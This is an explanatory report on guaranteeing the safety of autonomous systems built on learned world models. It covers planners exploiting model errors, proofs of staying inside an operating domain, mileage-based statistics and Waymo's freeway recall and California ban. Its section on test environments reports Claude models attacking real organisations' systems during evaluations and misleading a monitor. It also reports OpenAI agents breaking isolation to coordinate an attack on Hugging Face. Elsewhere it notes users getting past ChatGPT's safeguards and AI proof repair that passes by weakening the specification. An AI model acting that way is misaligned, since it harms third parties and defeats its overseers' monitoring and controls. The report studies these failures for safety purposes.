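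*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls a planner "an adversarial consumer of its own model". Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how adversarial a planner can be. In one of their tasks, an agent has to get through a door between two rooms. The planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best predicted results, and samples the next round around those, for 30 rounds. Tian and colleagues ran the current plan in a simulator after every round, on 148 problems.

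The plan succeeded on 56% of the problems after 11 rounds of search, 39% after 30, and 28% after 60, while the predicted results kept improving. The final plan of the 30-round search failed on about half of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. The model's predicted cost was no better than chance at telling these failures from successes.

This does not always happen. In six of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner tested, the search lost at most 8% of the problems it had solved. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners on a navigation task and found that all of them were too optimistic by nearly the same amount. It found no evidence that combining a gradient-based planner with sampling exploited the model more than sampling alone. Some of the optimism came from how the value estimates were trained.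 How much a planner exploits its model therefore has to be measured for each system.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if one policy ranks above another in the model but below it in the real world. The paper proves that, when the sets of states and actions are finite and policies can vary continuously, any model whose ranking of policies differs from the real one must reverse at least one pair, unless all policies are equally good in the model or in reality. This also holds among nearly optimal policies.

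The theorem doesn't establish that a planner will find the reversal or that the reversal matters. The paper therefore also derives a "safe horizon", the furthest a planner can look ahead with no reversal larger than ε:

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and δ is the largest gap between the model's probability for any event at the next step and the true probability. For ε = 1, the formula becomes 1 + 1/√δ. A gap of 1% allows 11 steps, which is about a second for a robot that makes ten decisions a second, but the robot takes nearly three seconds to stop from top speed. A gap of 0.01% allows 101 steps, so making the model a hundred times as accurate increases the number of steps only about ninefold.

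Asking for a good enough plan instead of the best one can help a lot. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, because this relieves the pressure to optimise. If the robot's planner picks at random among the plans that appear to leave at least 3 m, it chooses an unfamiliar street only about 4% of the time, compared with 92% before.

But this works only because good plans are common in the example. Suppose a developer generates 10,000 candidate policies, of which one is safe, and errors in the world model let one unsafe policy in a thousand pass the verifier. About eleven policies pass, ten of them unsafe. The verifier is working correctly, since all eleven satisfy the specification in the model.

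### Proving that the system stays inside

As one remedy, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a stricter specification, which also requires the system never to leave the domain where the model is accurate. This looks circular, because the company would be using the model to show that the robot stays inside the domain, but it trusts the model only if the robot stays inside.

The circle disappears if one considers the first exit. The argument has three premises:

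- The robot starts inside the domain.
- Whenever conditions are inside the domain, the model allows for everything that can really happen in the next step.
- In the model, no sequence of steps that starts inside the domain ever leaves it.

If the real robot left the domain, some step would be the first to take it outside. That step and every earlier one would have started inside the domain, so the model would allow for all these steps. The model would therefore allow a sequence that leaves the domain, which contradicts the proof. The argument uses only predictions that start inside the domain, so it doesn't matter how wrong the model is outside it.

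For example, suppose the robot's braking model is accurate up to a brake temperature of 300 °C, and one stop from top speed heats the brakes by at most 40 °C. If the company programs the robot to set off only when its brakes are below 250 °C, they never exceed 290 °C, so overheating cannot take the robot outside the domain.

This seems to be a sound answer to the circularity objection, but the premise about the next step is very strong. Frost violates it, because a braking model that omits weather does not account for friction falling overnight. The company can then claim only that the robot's own actions won't cause an exit. That claim is still useful because the runtime monitors then need to detect only outside causes.

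The robot can also leave the operating domain by changing a variable that the model omits, such as brake pad wear. If hard stops wear down the pads, and a stop with worn pads adds 60 °C, a robot that sets off at 249 °C reaches 309 °C, even though every step looked safe in the model.

Small errors matter near the boundary too. If the thermometer can read 12 °C too low, brakes that appear to be just under 250 °C may be at 262 °C, and one stop takes them to 302 °C. Lowering the threshold to 245 °C fixes this and leaves a 3 °C margin. Without a thermometer, the robot would have to add up the predicted heating and cooling, and an error of 1 °C per stop would use up the original 10 °C margin after ten stops.

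For learned models, searching for good plans makes the problem worse. The premise allows no exceptions, so a model can be accurate in nearly all of its domain and still violate it, and a planner is good at finding the exceptions. Tian and colleagues tried limiting every action to the range in the training data. In the door task, the share of solved problems that the planner later lost fell from 52% to 37%. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, the share stayed at 16%. Each action was within its range, but the model mispredicted the combination.

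Their own remedy worked better. A small network takes two successive predicted states and infers the total movement that would lead from one to the other. The planner then penalises plans whose actions don't add up to that movement. Success in the task with the door rose from 39% to 76%, which is still far from the certainty that the first-exit argument requires.

A rule against leaving the domain can also be too strict. The robot might have to move onto the pavement, which is outside its ODD, to avoid hitting a child. A sensible specification would prioritize avoiding the child over staying inside the ODD, and the company would then need a backup guarantee that covers the pavement.

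### Attackers

In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco found that they could immobilise a driverless car without breaking into its software by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. They posted videos encouraging others to do the same. A car has good reason to stop when there is an unexplained object on its bonnet, and the protesters exploited that caution.

An adversary can use misleading signs to fool an AI system through its sensors. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues showed that a few stickers on a stop sign, which a human driver would probably take for graffiti, could make an image classifier read it as a speed limit sign.

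A safety estimate based on past driving would have missed the cones. There may have been no cones on bonnets in the millions of miles driven before the videos, and afterwards the rate depended on how many people chose to try it. The Good–Turing estimate has the same weakness.

An attacker can also turn a rare failure into a regular one. Suppose the delivery robot's software misreads one street scene in a million. The fleet of 1,000 robots has 200,000 encounters a day, so a robot misreads a scene by chance about once every five days, usually where it does no harm. Someone with a copy of the software who tries 10,000 random scenes a day in a simulator would find one that it misreads after 100 days on average. They could then recreate that scene outside a school every morning, and every robot that passed would misread it.

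Backup sensors also give less protection than you would calculate from their failure rates, because an attacker who can fool two sensors will fool both at the same time.

Wang and colleagues insist that evidence about random errors does not apply to an attacker who adapts. Testing one fixed attack against one fixed defence doesn't show that the defence would hold against someone who knows how it works. They want claims about attacks to state what the attacker knows, what they can reach and how much they can spend. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar point about testing, using ChatGPT as an example. OpenAI evaluated it for months, but users got round its safety measures within a day of its release.

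Against an attacker, a proof does better than testing as long as the attacker stays within its premises. The delivery robot's proof covers every friction of at least 0.5, so an attacker gains nothing by choosing the worst road in the domain. They have to make a premise false, for instance by spilling diesel on the road, and they can find premises to target in the published ODD. The company can defend some of these premises, for example by making its sensors harder to tamper with. But measuring grip can't support the premise that nobody interferes with the road, because that depends on people's intentions.

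### Test environments that were not isolated

AI companies test whether their models can carry out cyberattacks by giving them practice targets, usually with the normal safeguards switched off. These tests are acceptable only if the models cannot reach anyone else's computers, so isolation is an operating condition. In 2026, that condition failed at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described three cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic added a fourth in September. In all four, the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected to the internet. The fourth case dated from January and went unnoticed for about seven months. The company's first search, of roughly 141,000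 transcripts, missed it.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models had repeatedly stated that their targets were simulated. It withdrew that account in September and now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards concluding that the targets were simulated, despite considerable evidence that the internet was real. In replays of the most serious case, the model kept attacking when the evidence was made clearer and stopped only when it was unambiguous. One of the new monitoring methods Anthropic tried afterwards would have missed this case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the surroundings were simulated too.

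Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the isolation had worked, but also that a model should behave acceptably when other protections fail. Both views seem right. In the terms used for the delivery robot, the company relied on the premise of the full guarantee and had no core guarantee that held without it.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, describes an incident in July in which agents at OpenAI broke the isolation meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

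The first-exit argument would have failed for a different reason in each case. Anthropic's models were outside their intended conditions from the start, so the premise about the starting point was false. OpenAI's agents got out through their own actions. The argument is supposed to rule that out, but it could have done so only if its model had included the route between the agents. METR found that together the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, so testing them one at a time would not have been enough to reveal the danger.

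## Widening the domain step by step

Suppose the delivery company wants to use its robot on wet roads with a friction coefficient of 0.4, below the declared minimum of 0.5. The braking formula predicts that the robot would stop from 12 m/s in 24.3 m, just within its sensor range of 25 m. But the company has never tested the formula on such roads, and it needs to do so without putting anyone at risk if the formula is wrong.

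### Envelope expansion in flight testing

Test pilots widen a new aircraft's operating domain through a process called envelope expansion. An aircraft's flight envelope is the set of speeds, altitudes and loads at which it can fly safely. On the first flights, the crew stays well inside the envelope that the engineers predicted. They then move outwards in small steps, usually changing one condition at a time, such as speed at a fixed altitude. After each step, engineers compare the measurements with their predictions, and the crew continues only if the two agree.

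One of the main dangers in flight testing is flutter, a vibration that draws energy from the airflow and can tear a wing off. Below the flutter speed, vibrations die away, but usually more slowly as the aircraft approaches that speed. The crew therefore shakes the wings slightly at each test speed, and the engineers measure how fast the shaking fades. If it fades more slowly than they predicted, the pilot slows down and the engineers correct their model. Because the fading can also slow abruptly, the crew increases speed in smaller steps near the predicted limit.

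The delivery company can do something similar on a test track, wetted until the friction at low speed is 0.4:

| Speed | Predicted stopping distance | Measured stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s | 7.6 m | 7.6 m |
| 8 m/s | 12.2 m | 12.4 m |
| 10 m/s | 17.7 m | 18.8 m |

The robot always stopped well within the specified 25 m. But at 10 m/s it needed 1.1 m more than predicted, which implies a friction coefficient of only 0.37. Tyres often grip a wet road less well at higher speeds, and the formula ignores this. If the coefficient falls by another 0.02 at 12 m/s, the robot will need 27 m to stop. The company should pause the tests here and correct the formula. If it had checked only whether the robot stopped in time, it would have gone on to the next speed.

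### What carries over to public roads

A company can also start somewhere easy on public roads, write down its predictions and expand in small steps. Waymo expands through closed-course trials and then phased testing on public roads, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). In Waymo's own announcements, cars first drive with a specialist on board, then without one but only for employees, and finally for the public. In August 2026, the company described driverless testing on Dallas freeways as "the final step before offering these routes to public riders".

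However, a pilot can choose the speed and altitude, while a car company can't control most road conditions. The company can stage a lane closure on a test track, but only the kinds of closure its engineers have thought of. It also can't change one condition at a time when it moves from city streets to freeways, because speed, traffic, road layout and the way crews close lanes all change together.

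Many failures on roads also happen without a trend that warns of them. A car may recognise 99 lane closures and drive into the hundredth. Recording how far ahead the car recognises each closure is probably the nearest equivalent to measuring how fast a vibration fades. If that distance is often much shorter than predicted, the company has a warning before any car enters a closed lane. But this wouldn't help with a closure that looks nothing like the others.

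Koopman and colleagues suggest a different order, in which the vehicle first drives very cautiously in a broad range of conditions and engineers then validate small, specific ODDs where it may do more. The delivery robot could drive on wet roads at 6 m/s, which its core guarantee covers, and go faster on each type of road after engineers test it there. The company would then collect evidence from new conditions under a guarantee that already holds. This approach suits a delivery robot better than a car on a freeway, where driving very slowly is itself dangerous.

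### How many miles are enough

If an event such as a fatal crash has probability p in each mile, and the miles are independent, then the chance of no event in n miles is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If events occur independently at a rate of p per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is 5% when pn is about 3. After n miles without an event, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing at least one event would have been more than 95%.

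Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, applied this calculation to road deaths. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse, they would have to drive this far without a death:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. This assumes no deaths, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To estimate such a death rate to within 20%, the cars would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. Testing for less serious events takes far less driving because they are more common. At the human rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, 1.6 million crash-free miles would be enough.

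Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not demonstrate safety against fatal crashes by test driving before release. This still seems right, although Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in their example. Waymo drove most of those miles while carrying passengers, in a growing number of places and with changing software, whereas their formula assumes a constant crash rate.

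### Why old miles do not count automatically

Suppose a company has driven 100 million miles, 1 million of them on freeways, without a serious crash. Its overall rate of serious crashes is at most 0.03 per million miles, with 95% confidence. But for freeways alone, the bound is 3 per million miles, a hundred times weaker.

The difference matters as soon as the company expands. If the true freeway rate is 1 crash per million miles, there is a 37% chance of no crash in the first million, so a clean record isn't surprising. If freeways then grow from 1% to 30% of the company's driving, with no change to the cars or roads, they alone contribute 0.3 crashes per million miles to the overall rate. This is ten times the bound the company calculated from its 100 million miles.

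The same reasoning applies within freeways. If one freeway mile in a thousand has a closed lane, the company has driven only about 1,000 miles past closures, and its bound there is 3 per thousand miles. Dividing the miles finely enough can make any record look worthless. The company has to argue which differences matter, and it needs some reason other than the mileage for treating a mile on one road as evidence about another.

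It also needs detailed logs. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to let a car carry out its plan. A log might record that the monitor made an error, but not whether the error was a false alarm or a missed danger. They find that such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use it cautiously. Their example of a better log records the type of road, the light, the weather, the speed range and the software version for each decision. A company would need the type of road to calculate its freeway bound.

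### Letting earlier evidence count

The 3/n bound doesn't use anything the company knew before it started driving. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge, but normally requires a complete prior distribution, a description of how likely each possible rate is before the data come in. Few people could justify one, and when events are rare the result depends heavily on the prior.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only a partial prior belief from the assessor. For example, an assessor might be 90% confident that a car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate, perhaps because a simple, well-verified backup system can stop the car. Many prior distributions fit this belief, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest final confidence.

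Write θ for the prior confidence, ε for the very low rate that the engineers aimed for, and p for the rate that the company wants to stay below. If there have been no deaths in n miles, the worst prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest on a rate just above p. The final confidence is then

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

If θ is 0.9 and p is the human rate, reaching 95% confidence takes 69 million death-free miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. If θ is 0.1, it takes 476 million.

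Most of the reduction in mileage comes from the prior belief, since an assessor who starts at 90% confidence needs to gain only five points to reach 95%, and one who starts at 95% needs no driving at all. A regulator should therefore look harder at where the 90% came from than at the mileage. The method also cannot support a claim better than ε, however many miles are driven, and deaths greatly increase the mileage it needs. In one example with 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues needed 79 billion miles for a claim that the classical method could support with 5 billion.

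They then consider a company that has driven 69 million death-free miles in City A and wants to make the same claim about City B. This depends on how confident the assessor is that the cars are at least as safe in B as in A:

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Death-free miles needed in B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The last figure is odd because the company needed only 69 million miles in City A, where it started with no record. This is because the assessor had a strong belief about the cars' safety in A, but for B has only the weaker belief that the cars are probably no less safe there. The remaining 20% allows for the possibility that the cars are nearly perfect in A but slightly too dangerous in B. More safe driving in A doesn't help rule this out, and beyond a certain point it increases the miles needed in B.

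*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), applies a similar method to a car that has driven through the winter and continues in the same city in summer. In their example, adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so they assume 90% confidence that summer is no worse. They also assume 80% confidence that the failure rate is very low in each season. Under these assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. The benefit levels off as winter scenarios accumulate.

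Both examples depend on the new conditions probably being no worse than the old ones. But companies usually expand from easy conditions to harder ones, such as from summer to winter or from quiet streets to freeways. Nobody can honestly make that assumption about harder conditions, so the method helps least with the expansions that most need evidence.

### Limiting the size of each step

The company can collect evidence about new conditions only by operating in them. It can limit the risk by requiring confidence only in the next stage of operation rather than the system's whole lifetime. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, a 2014 paper, makes this argument for airliners. An aircraft type may make between 100 million and a billion flights in its lifetime, but the tests before certification might include only about 1,000. Those tests may still give enough confidence for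 the first six months of service with a small fleet, and experience from those months then supports the next six with a larger fleet. Salako and Muhammad cite work by Bishop and colleagues that formalises this "confidence bootstrapping" for automated vehicles.

Suppose the delivery company is 90% confident that its backup controller has no dangerous faults, and has no idea how often a fault would cause a failure if there were one. Taking the worst case for that unknown rate gives these results:

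| Length of the next stage | Chance of no failure in it |
|---|---|
| same as the failure-free operation so far | at least 97% |
| ten times as long | at least 93% |
| unlimited | at least 90% |

Short stages make better use of the record and limit how many robots are on the street if there turns out to be a fault. But they work only if the company is willing to stop or return to an earlier stage when something goes wrong. Also, 90% confidence that there are no faults may be reasonable for a small controller that engineers have verified, but hardly for a neural network that interprets camera images.

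### Extending a safety case

Companies present such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. When the context widens, some of the argument still holds, and the company has to work out which parts. If it wants its robot to drive after dark, the result might look like this:

| Claim | After dark |
|---|---|
| On a level road with friction of 0.5, full braking slows the robot by 4.9 m/s every second | carries over |
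| The brakes act within 0.5 s | carries over if night driving puts no extra load on the processor |
| The sensors detect stationary obstacles 25 m ahead | needs tests in the dark |
| The robot leaves its domain about once every 1,000 hours | needs a new estimate, because frost mostly forms at night |
| Someone collects a stopped robot within 20 minutes | needs evidence about night staff |

The braking proof carries over to the wider domain because it covers every road with enough friction, however often the robot meets one. The estimate of how often the robot leaves its domain does not carry over, because it depends on how often the robot meets such roads. Proofs whose premises are still true tend to carry over better than statistics when a domain is widened.

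The company also has to consider how conditions interact. Headlights reflecting off a wet road might hide an obstacle that the robot would detect on a dry night or a wet day, and tests of darkness alone would not reveal this.

Fraunhofer IESE's *Cross-Domain Safety Analysis to Support ODD Expansion for Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes software that helps with this sorting. Engineers link each safety requirement and analysis to the parts of the ODD it depends on. When the ODD changes, an algorithm follows the links and lists the requirements that need attention. Broad categories such as "humans at risk" let it compare settings as different as a warehouse and a public road. The institute, which sells this kind of help to companies, wrote that it had found no established method for documenting ODDs in a form suited to safety engineering.

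The algorithm can follow only links that someone has recorded. Perhaps the robot has few collisions by day because pedestrians see it coming. If nobody recorded that link, the list won't include it, for the same reason that an ODD can't exclude a condition nobody thought of.

### Waymo's freeway service

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after years of driving on city streets. Its cars had already encountered cones and closed lanes in cities, so a claim that they could handle roadworks might have seemed to apply on freeways too.

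NHTSA's recall report, as amended on 2 July 2026, describes what followed. On 11 April one car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone on a freeway, and on 19 April five more did so. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned about closures and responded to them. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. The report refers to "these and other events", so cars entered construction zones at least 13 times.

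One of the two defects listed in the report is wrongly prioritising other hazards over construction zones. Anyone extending a safety case has to look for interactions like this, because a car can be good at recognising cones and good at avoiding hazards and still prioritise wrongly when it meets both.

On 8 June, Waymo's safety board decided to recall all 3,871 vehicles capable of driverless freeway operation. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned closures, much as it had done with floods, and made remote staff better able to help a car that enters one. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and every affected car had the new software four days later. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reported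 on 30 July that the cars would return to Bay Area freeways within days.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, according to the Associated Press article *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, on Highway 280, a car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. Paoletto reports that the department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and repeated entries into construction zones despite earlier corrective actions. Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

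The company then paused freeway driving everywhere else too. It had offered it in five areas, namely the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. The pause was still news on 20 November, when Anderson (2026) covered it in *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S.*

Waymo did several things that envelope expansion calls for. It opened freeways in only some of its cities, and in May it pulled back the day after its cars entered closed lanes. It was slower in April, when its review began nine days after the first entry. The decision to go forward again was probably the weak point. The 13 entries fell on three days in about six months of service. If each day counts as one incident and there were no others, the rate was one every two months. At that rate, there would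 be about an 11% chance of no incidents between 25 June and 5 November, so even having none in that period would have been only moderate evidence that the new software had helped. Waymo would have needed about six months without an incident to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all.

This calculation is rough because the amount of freeway driving changed over the year. Waymo presumably also had evidence from simulation and test tracks that the recall report doesn't describe.

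### Fewer injuries and repeated entries

Waymo's overall record is very good. On its safety page, Waymo reports that over 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury (841 fewer) than human drivers would have been over the same distance. They were in 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death. The counts include crashes that were not the Waymo car's fault. Waymo uses the crash reports it must file with NHTSA, and publishes the list so others can repeat the analysis.

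The human figures exclude freeways, however, so they can't be used to judge how safely Waymo drives there. The 82% reduction is also an average, which a rare problem would barely change. It corresponds to roughly 180 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. If each of the 13 entries in April and May had injured someone, the reduction would still have been 81%.

The recall report has the opposite weakness. It describes specific failures but doesn't give the number of freeway miles or how many closures the cars handled correctly. Human drivers enter closed lanes too, and without a rate for either group, the entries can't show whether Waymo's cars are worse. They do show that the cars had a repeated problem in one part of their domain, and that the first two rounds of changes didn't eliminate it. They are no reason to doubt the results on city streets.

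California's decision fits both records. It removed freeways from the domain and kept city streets, where the evidence of safety is strong. But according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), the restriction applies to Waymo's permit for driverless testing as well as its public service, so Waymo can't collect driverless miles on California freeways to support its return. It will have to rely on simulation, test tracks, cars with a human driver, or freeways in other states, and argue that this evidence carries over to California.

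## How often a guarantee has to be re-established

A guarantee can lapse even if nobody widens its domain. Suppose the delivery company proves in March that its robot is safe in one district. By September a software update has slowed the robot's reactions, a shop has started renting out fast electric scooters, and a new by-law requires robots to stop at least 1 m short of any obstacle. Each change makes a different part of the guarantee out of date.

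### What goes out of date

| Change | What is out of date | Work needed |
|---|---|---|
| The update slows reactions from 0.5 s to 0.6 s | the proof | repeat the proof |
| Scooters travel faster than the model allows | the world model | measure their speeds, correct the model, repeat the proof |
| The by-law requires a 1 m gap | the specification | rewrite the specification, repeat the proof |

A proof covers only the system that the engineers analysed. With the slower reactions, the robot needs 21.9 m to stop from top speed, which is still within its sensor range of 25 m. But the old proof assumed a reaction time of 0.5 s, so it no longer applies. The engineers can prove the new claim without going back to the street, because the street hasn't changed.

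Suppose a world model assumes that nothing on the street moves faster than 7 m/s, and scooters that reach 9 m/s later appear there. The old proof is still mathematically correct, but any guarantee about moving obstacles now rests on a false premise. Someone has to measure speeds on the street to check the assumption.

The robot already complies with the by-law, since it stops with 3.1 m to spare. The old proof showed only that the robot doesn't hit anything, so the engineers still have to prove the stronger claim.

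The company knows about its own update and should hear about the by-law. Nobody has to tell it about the scooters.

### Schedules, known changes and warnings

The company can re-establish its guarantee on a schedule, after a known change, or after a warning from a runtime monitor.

Rechecking a guarantee after known changes wastes little work and suits software updates, but it depends on someone reporting the change. A monitor can detect some unreported changes, but only those that affect something it measures, and often only after an assumption has failed.

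Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes continuous verification, in which an agent keeps comparing its world model with its surroundings. In the paper's example, an agent delivers packages in a warehouse. If traffic patterns shift and its safety margin shrinks, the verifier can reject risky updates to its behaviour and direct it to collect more data. The agent might also find a shortcut it has rarely used. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but only because the agent has never seen the forklifts there. The agent has too little data from the shortcut to test this prediction, so the verifier has to mark the shortcut as uncertified.

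A scheduled check can find changes that nobody reported and no monitor detected. It takes the same work whether or not anything has changed, and on average it finds a change half an interval after the change occurs. A company that uses all three methods can therefore base its schedule on how often the other two miss a change, which should be less often than changes occur.

### Deployment for a finite period

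Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI system for a finite period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless someone has successfully verified it again. If people forget a check, the delivery robot then stays in the depot instead of continuing to drive. The company should choose an expiry time when the robot is already in the depot, because shutting down in the middle of a junction could create a new hazard.

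A shorter period also makes verification easier, because the verifier has fewer future steps to consider. And it strengthens the guarantee, because their bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ falls as the number of steps n grows. With an error probability ε of at most 0.0001 per step, the specification holds with these probabilities:

| Steps | Probability of at least |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |

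Solving for n gives the longest period for a required probability c:

n = ln(c) / ln(1 − ε)

For a probability of 99%, this is 100 steps, or ten seconds for a robot that makes ten decisions a second. To cover a ten-hour working day at 99%, ε would have to be about one in 36 million, and it's hard to see how anyone could establish such a figure for a city street.

The bound also holds only if ε limits the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. If ε limits only the overall chance at each step, each error might occur in a different run. The guaranteed probability is then only 1 − nε, which is 99% for 100 steps but zero for 10,000.

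Renewing the permission does not make these errors rarer. If each day has a 99% chance of passing without one, the chance of 100 such days in a row is 37%, however carefully the company verifies the robot each night. Renewal does help with errors that last, such as a wrong limit on scooter speeds, because the company can find them in a check and correct the model.

### Deriving an interval

Suppose that lasting changes that break an assumption arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year. The chance of none in T years is e^(−λT). To keep the chance of at least one below q, the company needs

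T < −ln(1 − q) / λ

With λ = 0.5 and q = 1%, T is 0.0201 years, or 7.3 days, so the company has to check about once a week. Other intervals give these results:

| Interval | Chance of a change between two checks | Average time per year with a false assumption |
|---|---|---|
| a day | 0.14% | 6 hours |
| a week | 0.95% | 1.7 days |
| a month | 4.1% | 7.5 days |
| a year | 39% | 78 days |

The chance of a change during the year is 39% in every row. More frequent checks reduce how long the robot drives on a false assumption, so the last column is probably a better basis for choosing an interval than the 1% limit.

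The table assumes that every check finds every change and that the company immediately stops the robot or fixes the problem. If each check finds only half of the changes, a typical change lasts three times as long. Repeating the proof every week would not find the scooters, because the proof takes the speed limit in the model as given.

The formula also needs a value for λ, which is hard to measure when changes are rare. A company that has seen no such change in its first year can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 a year. If it cautiously assumed that upper limit, it would have to check every 29 hours. Its record also leaves out any changes that nobody noticed, which are the main reason for scheduling checks.

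The rate isn't constant either. Roadworks and new vehicles come in waves, and people may change their habits because the robots are there. Expansion also increases the rate. If the company operates in 20 districts, each with its own assumptions and a rate of 0.5 changes a year, the total rate is 10 changes a year. To keep the chance of a change in any district between checks below 1%, the company would have to check all of them about every nine hours.

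A more cautious world model reduces the need for checks. If the model allowed for road users travelling at up to 15 m/s, the scooters would not have invalidated it. The robot would have to drive more slowly near moving traffic, but the company might prefer that to measuring the street every week.

### Repairing a proof

Re-establishing a guarantee takes the least work when engineers reuse most of the old one. They start with change-impact analysis, which lists the claims that a change affects, as Fraunhofer's software does for an operational design domain (ODD). A program can then recheck the old proof against the new system and repair whatever fails.

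Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, tested how well safety proofs survive changes to a program that don't affect its results. They made 458 variants of 185 small programs, each proved to compute exactly the same results as the original, and checked the original safety proofs against them. Every proof still worked when they only gave the program's result a temporary name, but when they moved code into a separate function, only 4% of the human-written proofs and between 13% and 27% of those from three specialised AI models still worked.

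Most of the repairs were small, though. Changing a single name fixed 51 of the 54 human-written proofs that were eligible for this repair, and 58 of 85 AI-written ones. The programs with human-written proofs were typically one line long, so these results may not carry over to a delivery robot's software.

A failed proof is therefore weak evidence that an update has made the system dangerous, since all 458 variants behaved exactly as before. The company should still treat the guarantee as lapsed for the new version. Meanwhile, it can keep running the old version if that version's proof and world model are still valid.

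AI models can now do much of the repair, which creates another risk. A model asked to fix the braking proof might raise the minimum friction from 0.5 to 0.6. The proof would then pass, but the guarantee would no longer cover roads with friction between 0.5 and 0.6. *CAPRI* (2026) addresses this with a separate program that checks whether a repair has changed any text the developer wanted to protect. *Curriculum proof repair with learned counterexamples* (2026) builds a similar rule into training by rejecting repairs that alter the program or the user's specification.

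Other changes need new mathematics. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes extending a large proof about a garbage collector, a program that reclaims unused memory. The original proof did not cover programs that modify data after creating it, which can make older objects point to newer ones. People designed much of the extension and started proving it by hand, then used AI to help finish. Reviewers still had to read the theorem statements and definitions, but these are far shorter than the proofs.

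### Safety cases that change during operation

A company also has to keep its safety case up to date, including the parts that rest on measurements. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), Denney, Pai and Habli introduced the term "dynamic safety case" for one that engineers keep revising throughout a system's life. The paper describes moving from the "world as imagined" during design to the world that operators observe. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires companies to track safety performance indicators, measurements that can reveal when a claim in the safety case is violated.

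The delivery company claims in its safety case that a robot leaves its domain about once every 1,000 hours. Its fleet of 1,000 robots works 10,000 hours a day, and the monitor described earlier raises about 9 real alarms and 200 false ones each day. Suppose the exit rate doubles. If staff investigate every alarm, they find about 18 real ones the next day. At the old rate, they would find that many on only about one day in 200, so the company learns of the change almost at once. If the company only counts alarms, it sees the daily total rise from 209 to 218. Since the total normally varies by about 14 from day to day, the increase takes about ten days to stand out.

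Researchers disagree about how to turn such data into confidence. *CUBICS* (2026) criticises existing monitors because they usually report only whether the system has violated a constraint, without a probability of failure, and because it may be uncertain whether the vehicle was in rain or darkness at the time. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses the indicators to update an opinion about each claim. Subjective logic divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which distinguishes a claim with little evidence from one with much conflicting evidence.

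Updates can also relax precautions. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) proposes that companies work out which precautions they can legitimately relax, as well as which parts of the system and its safety case need changing. That is reasonable, but relaxing a precaution needs more care than tightening one. If the robots slow down near schools and have no accidents there, the slow driving may be the reason.

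### Changes approved in advance

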